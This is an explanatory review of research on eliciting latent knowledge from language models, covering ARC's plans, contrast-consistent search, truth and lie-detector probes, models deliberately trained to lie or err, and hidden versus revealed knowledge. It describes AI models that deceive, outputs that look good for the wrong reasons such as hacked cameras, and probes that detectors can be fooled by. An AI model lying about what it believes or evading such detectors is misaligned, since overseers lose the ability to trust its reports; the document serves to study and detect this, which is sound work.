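Whether anything stays unreadable depends on which problems are hard to compute. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), so arguments that rely on it no longer work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, is still open. If P equalled NP, finding a short, fast decoder that fits a set of labelled scenes would also be quick, at least in theory, but that decoder could still be the human simulator.

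Cryptography depends on a separate assumption, that some problems are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Neither the refutation nor a proof that P differs from NP would settle whether such problems exist. Assumptions about particular problems can also fail. In early December 2026, according to the newsletter *AI #197*, US government agencies and several large technology companies issued statements about recent cryptographic advances and urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. So a particular scrambled fact may not stay unreadable.

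### The Alignment Research Center in 2026

In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge could be solved in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center has since changed its approach, as a visitor describes in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). It now focuses on the matching sampling principle, which the centre's Jacob Hilton presents as a conjecture in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The conjecture is that whatever one can estimate by running a system on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well by analysing how the system works. For simple networks with random weights, the centre has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than random sampling does. It has also launched a public contest to improve on its methods for such networks.

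For trained models, the aim is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never done so in a test, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Scrambling is an obstacle here too, so the centre proposes monitoring the training. Winer thinks researchers could probably record each fact as the model learns it and pass it to the program that makes the estimate, whereas extracting everything from the finished weights would be completely infeasible. If a harmful plan relied on a scientific fact that people didn't know, the program would have that fact too. This would provide much of the protection Demski hoped to get from the planning conjecture, without requiring a simple decoder for the finished network.

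The plan is far from complete. Winer says that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The part closest to the SmartVault is a proposal to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, such as hacked cameras. Nobody has turned the proposal into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold.

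Christiano has returned to lead the centre. In *returning to arc* (2026), he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives that less than even odds. The second bet resembles his earlier hope that an honest reporter need not be much more complex than the predictor, but it concerns how hard the explanation is to find rather than how large it is. He puts the chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

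## Has the decoder found what the model takes to be true?

Even if the owners of the SmartVault find a short, fast decoder that correctly answers every question they can check, they still won't know what it is reading. Representing facts helps a model predict text, but so does representing what most people believe, what a particular character would say, and how likely a sentence is to appear. On easy questions these mostly agree. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is true, nearly everyone believes it, an honest assistant would say it, and it is a likelier sentence than "The Sun orbits the Earth". A probe trained on such sentences could be reading any of these. The human simulator had to compute what people would conclude, but here the network may already contain that conclusion in a form a linear probe can read.

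### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are part of the problem, because people can only label what they can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They reasoned that a model that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false, and they expected few other features to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that has this property:

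1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call the two texts x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations for the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. All the x⁺ texts end in "Yes" and all the x⁻ texts in "No", so a probe could separate them by the last word alone. To hide this difference, subtract the average "Yes" activations from each set of "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No".
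4. Train a linear probe that turns each set of activations into a probability p that the text is true.
5. To answer a question, take the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "Yes" if it is above 0.5.

Training the probe means minimising, on average over the questions,

loss = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))².

The consistency term, in square brackets, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 50% would meet this condition, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 90% and 20% give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

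The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that got every answer backwards would do equally well. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the "true" end without labels.

Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, all from 2021 or earlier, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also started prompts with wrongly answered questions to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if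 UnifiedQA still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, so the result made CCS look like a way to read latent knowledge.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Let h be any feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency term is [h + (1 − h) − 1]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss is therefore the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is

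½ [h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

So this probe is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, and all it does is report whether the number of letters is even.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that for any probe, even an imperfect one, there is another with the same loss that gives whatever answers we like. To change an answer, we replace each of the two probabilities with one minus its value. The quantity in the square brackets then changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same in a corrected version of the loss that treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0.

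These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can be one of them or that training would find it. To report whether the number of letters is even, a probe must score the "Yes" text high and the "No" text low when it is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. This is an exclusive-or of the last word and the feature, which a linear probe can read only if the network has already computed it. Truth is also an exclusive-or, since whether "Are cats mammals? No" is true depends on both the fact and the last word. Combining the last word with the fact has an obvious use in a network, but combining it with the number of letters has none. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on which other features networks combine with the last word.

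Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and tried to read from its activations whether each review was positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points, and also tried two standard methods that look for the largest differences in the activations. All the methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

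Nobody would put such words in a real prompt, so in the next experiment the prompt stated, again at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Probes on a model trained to follow instructions were less easily thrown off, but they also predicted Alice's opinion once the prompt had repeated it several times. In a third experiment, the prompt never stated her opinion on the text in question and only showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, avoids saying that a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers that she would give about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answers here.

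A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but CCS failed to find them. It is less clear what CCS found instead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the CCS probe in the Alice experiment may only detect whether the word after her name matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than track her opinion.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why CCS follows whatever is most prominent. On Meta's Llama-2-7b, CCS scored 99 to 100% on three sets of simple facts, but only 59% on a harder test of reasoning about everyday events and 54% on another about what follows from a text. They also trained probes with only one of the two terms in the loss. On the simple facts, the confidence term gave 96 to 100% and the consistency term 64 to 70%, so the consistency term,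 which expressed the original idea about truth, contributed little. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. When two texts differ in little except their truth, such a direction is often the one that separates true from false.

Further consistency requirements might exclude "Banana" but would not exclude a consistent person's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps to predict what they write. Burns had suggested that so few features would resemble truth that researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short.

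### Sentences with "not" in them

A probe trained with labels can fail in a similar way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled statements about animals, cities and other subjects. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on the same facts with "not" added.

| What they tested | Probe never saw negated sentences in training | Probe also saw negated sentences on another subject |
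|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Statements about companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated statements about companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A score of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probes were detecting something that often gives the wrong answer for negated sentences. They might, for example, have responded to whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On plain sentences paired with their negations, CCS had a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 97% and negated ones 4%, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which the normalisation was supposed to hide.

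*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures may be due more to the language model than to the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the layer matters too. A linear probe's multipliers define a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they got nearly all of them backwards. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements handled both kinds. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, but they also used an older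 model.

Poulis and colleagues did not find a single direction for truth, even in later layers. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Probes also failed to generalize to harder tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many cities in a list of two are in France had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was there, but in another direction. The network may have several narrow truth features, or it may have a single one that a probe trained on one kind of sentence finds only approximately.

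Levinstein and Herrmann don't think that better training data would be enough, because on statements that people can label, a probe for "true and commonly believed" does as well as a probe for "true". They argue that doing without labels doesn't help either, because for any statement

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1,

so this property passes a test of consistency as well. Their example is weaker than it looks, though. It requires the probe to apply one property to the plain sentence and a different one to its negation. If the probe applied "true and commonly believed" to both, an obscure truth would fail the test, because neither the truth nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. "What most people believe" is a better example, because people who accept a sentence usually reject its negation.

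They also argue that a probe can be accurate without reporting the model's beliefs. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You could forecast accurately by reversing them. Your forecasts would depend entirely on what he told you, but they wouldn't be what he believes, as you could tell from the stocks he buys. Training rewards a probe for accuracy, so it may likewise reverse or recombine the information it reads from the model.

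### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. They wrote 12 sets of questions and trained eight models on each set separately. For example, when the prompt named Bob, models learned to answer that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, or that a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, as in 27 + 34 = 71.

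Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice's name and then used them on Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so the training didn't favour a probe for either one. In the middle layers, the probes usually continued to give the correct answer for Bob. In later layers, some of them switched to Bob's mistakes. The paper measures success by

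share of the gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling comes from a probe trained on Alice's answers and the floor from one trained on Bob's. The best probe, which used labels and read both texts of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap.

The owners of the SmartVault could label only easy cases, so Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For example, a question about a city counted as harder if the city was small, and a sum counted as harder if its numbers were large. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between them, while CCS recovered 54%. CCS needs no labels, so they also trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but it then recovered only 15%.

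These are the most encouraging results for probes, but Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained the models to make these errors. Each model had already learned to answer such questions, and a small amount of further training taught it to give different answers when the prompt contained Bob's name. The easiest way for a network to do this may be to work out the right answer as before and change it in the last layers, which would explain why probes worked best on the middle layers. A model that had absorbed a misconception from its training text might not represent the right answer in any layer. In several of the prompts, the question is what Bob thinks, so Bob's answer is correct. Because Alice is always right, a probe for "what Alice would say" would also get the same score as a probe for the truth.

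In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney first confirmed each hidden belief in the model's written reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to choose the models.

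### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Other recent tests use distractions that could occur in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods could identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct when a character agreed with one of them at random. Adding the character lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Given statements by politicians, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, including a probe trained on labelled comparisons between numbers.

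Newer methods that don't need labels are more accurate than CCS. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, where CCS scored 63%. But a widely shared opinion is also consistent and easy to predict, and a method that needs less computation and is about as accurate was among those that sorted politicians' statements by political leaning. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes repairing CCS by normalising the activations separately within groups that share a distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tests, and it did not change their conclusions.

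von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They define a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is an ordinary helpful assistant with no reason to lie, and they asked whether probes follow this belief or the character's. At first, the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction to play a flat-earther. They therefore also placed both answers after the same instruction.

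In three further tests, the correct answer was at a disadvantage. In one, examples in the prompt made the wrong answer more likely. In another, the prompt described a character who privately believed the wrong answer. In the last, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| How the probe was trained | Different instructions | Same instruction | Wrong answer likelier | Character believes wrong answer | Wrong answer obeys format |
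|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the last column suggest that the older probes largely learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. This is usually hard to see in training data, because a model trained to be honest follows its instructions by telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe passes because they added training examples in which the model is instructed to give a wrong answer. Its score of 0.98 when both answers follow the same instruction is better evidence, since they did not train it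 on such characters. But other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three further tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instruction.

This makes it risky to use a truth probe to find out whether a model's beliefs have changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that after training on bad medical advice, Llama 3.3 70B had higher probe readings for statements that denied historical events or endorsed people responsible for atrocities. The readings were higher still in a version that misbehaved more often. The model may have come to accept these statements, or the probe may partly track what suits the character the model is now playing.

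### How to tell a belief from a represented opinion

The most informative questions would be ones that the model gets wrong. Suppose that a model consistently places a small town in the wrong country, that few people share the mistake, and that nothing in the prompt suggests it. A probe that reads the model's view should report the wrong country, while a probe for what most people believe should not. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a similar condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. But Burns, Mallen and their colleagues scored their probes against the correct answers, so a probe that faithfully reported a model's mistakes would have scored lower. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the default belief in their data is always true and usually matches what textbooks say. Even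 their best probe may therefore be reading something other than the model's belief.

Researchers can also change the feature and see what else changes. If it represents Alice's opinion that a bridge is closed, changing it should affect the model's predictions of what Alice will say and which way she will drive. If it represents the model's own view, the change should also affect the route the model plans for someone who has never met Alice, and its prediction of what a well-informed stranger would say about the bridge. A change in the model's answer to "Is the bridge closed?" isn't enough, because changing a feature for what the current character would say could have the same effect.

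Such tests might find no view that the model relies on in every role. The model could use one set of assumptions as an assistant and another as a flat-earther, with neither more basic than the other. "What the model takes to be true" would then have no definite meaning until someone specified the role. von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's role for safety, because a false answer can harm its reader whether or not the model was playing a character.

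## Do models compute answers that they do not give?

Researchers trained the quirky models to give wrong answers. People often claim that ordinary models, which nobody has trained to hide anything, also know more than their outputs show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made this claim testable by using the same scale to measure what a model knows and what its output reveals.

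### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

They take a factual question and collect many candidate answers, some of which may be different names for the same right answer. A scoring function then gives each candidate a number. The model's knowledge of the question, according to that function, is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. A scoring function is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of the answers to a set of questions if some internal function has a higher average K on those questions than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

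One of their external scores is the probability that the model would write the candidate answer when asked the question. Another adjusts this probability for the candidate's length. For the checking score, they show the model the question and the candidate, then measure the probability the model assigns to the reply that the candidate is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe.

In one of their examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

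| Candidate | Right? | Writing probability | Checking score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. Ranked by writing probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. The checking score ranks more pairs correctly, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and ties don't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. However, it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so using 50% as the cutoff for true would reject all six answers. K doesn't measure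 this because it only compares answers with one another.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions each about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, subjects chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, another language model graded the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, chosen so that facts learned from them would not help with the test. As a check, they also trained classifiers on the words alone. On a balanced test, these classifiers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 64% for a probe.

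The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four subjects. Its advantage over the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or about 40% overall. These figures are relative, so if the best external score had a K of 0.5, a 40% advantage would give the probe a K of 0.7. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the advantage was 12.5%.

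The checking score was always the best external score, and Llama's gap is small largely because its checking score was so high. The gap is far larger if the external measure includes only the answers Llama writes, and not its judgments of answers it is given.

### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates and found that, for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer although the model had not produced it in any sample. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

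Some of these cases may be luck. The 1,000 samples for the Volvo question contained only five different answers, and if all five had been wrong, random scores would have ranked an added correct answer first one time in six. But luck can explain only a few of the cases about spouses, where each question had more than 200 different candidate answers on average.

Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' default answers to 23.7%. Always choosing a right answer when the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%, so the probe often failed to pick out right answers that the models had produced.

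Whether a model produces an answer also depends on how much it can compute first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that with reasoning on, models gave right answers that they had missed in up to 100 samples with it off. Meaningless text also helped. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it answered 55.4% of questions like those in *Inside-Out* correctly, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. Both studies include Qwen3-32B, so researchers could check whether reasoning brings out the answers that its probe ranks first but its samples never contain. If it does, someone who defines knowledge as giving right answers can count those facts as knowledge too.

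### A model that answers yes every time

The logic test by Villuri and colleagues allows only two answers. Half of its 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every conclusion, so it was right half the time, while a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.96.

They then looked at the model's own logit margin,

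m = score for YES − score for NO.

The software picks YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin was above zero on all 1,200 trials, but it was usually higher when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.89. Suppose m is 4.0 and 3.4 for two valid conclusions, and 2.6 and 2.1 for two invalid ones. The model answers YES to all four and gets two right. If the threshold were 2.93 instead of zero, it would get all four right.

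Villuri and colleagues fitted such a threshold for each kind of argument using only the other kinds, as they had done with the probe. The average threshold was 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half the answers are YES, worked equally well. The median method needs no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

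Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the ranking of the trials by margin changed much less. So the examples seem mainly to have moved the margins relative to the threshold. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, which was higher than any threshold could achieve. Reasoning therefore probably added new computation.

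Larger models did better:

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model gave worse answers than the middle one mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The largest model's margin ranked conclusions almost as well as the probe did, so anyone who could see its scores would have learned very little more from its activations.

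Across five models and 90 variations of the prompt, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, but the ranking changed much less. A threshold fitted to one wording worked less well on others. *RBCorr* (2026) likewise found that models' scores for fixed answers depend heavily on the model, the dataset and the prompt. No threshold helped when arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO. In one such case, the 4-billion-weight model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards.

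### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers reveal nothing, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A better threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | A method that uses the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither of these |

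By this test, the smallest model is mostly miscalibrated. Its probe still beats its margin by 0.076, so a small part of the information the probe detects may be concealed. "Absent" is a strong word for the last case, since a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, and elsewhere the paper uses "undetected".

The probe could reach a high AUC even if the model hadn't worked out whether the conclusion followed, because some false conclusions sound implausible on their own. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained the probe again. Its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. For conclusions with an added negation, it reached 0.933 without the premises. The premises mattered much more when the false conclusion swapped who did what to whom in the true one, where the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

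They designed a maze task to remove such clues. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model must classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. Every false position is the true endpoint of another route with the same number of moves, so true and false positions look alike. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

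Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to the absent case. On routes of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This gap of 0.118 is larger than in the logic task, even though the model could do only part of the calculation. So we can't conclude from the tiny gap at 8 billion weights that output scores will reveal nearly everything on other tasks.

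### What the visible answer gives away

Most earlier evidence came from models that wrote their own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect mistakes from activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7B, these probes reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. When the researchers sampled 30 answers and chose the one the probe rated highest, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. But probes trained on one task rarely outperformed output scores on another task.

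Detecting a mistake is also easier than knowing the right answer. A probe may detect only that the model is unsure, so Gekhman and colleagues rank the candidate answers to each question separately.

Villuri and colleagues found another problem when they had models write conclusions themselves. A simple classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the probe did. When correctness was judged by matching keywords, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful grading of conclusions from a model with 4 billion weights, the visible features gave an AUC of 0.947 and the probe only 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many mistakes without looking inside the network.

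This doesn't refute Orgad and colleagues, because the length of a trivia answer probably reveals less about whether it is right. But they compared their probes with output scores, not with features of the visible text, so they can't rule out the same explanation.

The difficulty of a question can also mislead researchers. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that a probe could predict, after only four tokens of reasoning, whether a model would solve a maths problem, with an AUC of 0.84. However, the model solved 85% of the easy problems in the test and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe that only recognised hard problems would also do well. The AUC fell to 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at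 most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. They improved predictions of whether the model would decline to answer or make something up by 7.4 points. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that declining depends on the model itself, whereas correctness depends on the world and need not be represented in the model.

### A badly set threshold cannot explain everything

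A bad threshold of the kind Villuri and colleagues describe can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. A bias toward calling candidates correct raises all of a model's checking scores but doesn't change their order, so K stays the same. The gap should therefore be compared with the probe's advantage over the margin, since both measure ranking. In the logic task, the probe's relative advantage is about 9% for the smallest model and under 1% for the largest. Gekhman and colleagues found a relative gap of 14% to 57% for models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

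Biases that differ between candidate answers could explain some of this. "BMW" is a common name, and a model may tend to write it in answer to any question about manufacturers. When the only options are YES and NO, one number corrects the bias, but an open question may need a different correction for every possible answer. Gekhman and colleagues corrected only for length. They also trained their probe on labelled answers, while the external scores had no training. They compared the probe with three external scores, although their definition requires it to beat every possible one.

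Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, corrected for biases between three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown". On a logic test with unfamiliar words, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. In one case, where the right answer was "true", it gave "true" a score of −5.89, "false" −6.18 and "unknown" −3.49. The correction added 3.25 to every score for "true" and 1.55 to every score for "false". This raised "true" to −2.64 and "false" to −4.63, so "true" had the highest score. These two adjustments, fitted without labels, raised accuracy on the test from 33% to 60%. A probe trained with labels reached 83%, so the correction closed about half the gap. The rest could be hidden knowledge, biases that vary from question to question, or something the probe learned from its labels.

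Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, make a stronger case for concealment. Their probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than two models' own answers on a test of truthfulness, but barely more accurate on most tests of factual knowledge. They then edited the activations so that the part that predicts the model's choice matched the probe's answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the truthfulness test from 57% to as much as 74%. But the edit gives the model the probe's answer, so it could work just as well if the probe, rather than the model, had computed that answer.

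Some of the other gaps that Park and colleagues found look more like bias. On questions about age stereotypes, where the right answer is often that nobody can tell, Llama chose that option far less often than the probe did. They did not check how much of the probe's 29-point advantage would remain after correcting for this preference.

### Which decoders count?

If knowledge means giving right answers, the 0.6-billion-weight model can't judge these arguments, at least until the prompt includes worked examples. The definition of L-knowledge is easier to meet in one way, because a program that subtracts two scores and compares the result with 2.93 is very short and fast. But that program is wrong 19% of the time, so it would meet only the relaxed version of the definition, with a required accuracy of 80% or less. The checking score takes much more computation, because the program has to run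 the whole model again on a new prompt.

Both the margin and the probe count as linear decoders for V-information, because the margin is a weighted sum of the final activations. The choice between them matters little for the largest model in the logic task but much more for the short mazes.

The margin is also the strongest candidate for knowledge on Christiano's account, because the model uses it to choose its answer. In the smallest model, differences in the margin never changed that answer. But a margin that tracks validity can still lower the training loss, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns, not on the word the software picks. Neither Villuri and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues have shown that the model uses the extra information that the probes find.

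### An experiment that could decide

To distinguish hidden knowledge from badly calibrated output, researchers could train a second decoder on the same labelled questions as the probe in *Inside-Out*, but without access to the model's internal states. It would use only output scores and answer length: each candidate's writing probability, checking score and length, and how readily the model gives or accepts that candidate for other questions of the same kind. If its K on new questions matched the probe's, the gap would have come from biases that anyone with the output scores could correct. If the probe still had a higher K, that would be much better evidence of hidden knowledge.

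The researchers would also have to pair the candidates with the wrong questions, as Villuri and colleagues did when they removed the premises. If a probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first when the question is about a BMW engine, it is responding to the name rather than to a fact about the B58.

If the probe passed both tests, deleting the direction it reads would show whether the model uses the information. If this worsened the model's own ranking of the candidates more than deleting random directions did, that would suggest that it does. If nothing changed, the activations might still contain answers that the output doesn't reveal, but there would be no evidence that the model acts on them, which Christiano's account requires.

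## What it takes to show that a fact is stored in the weights

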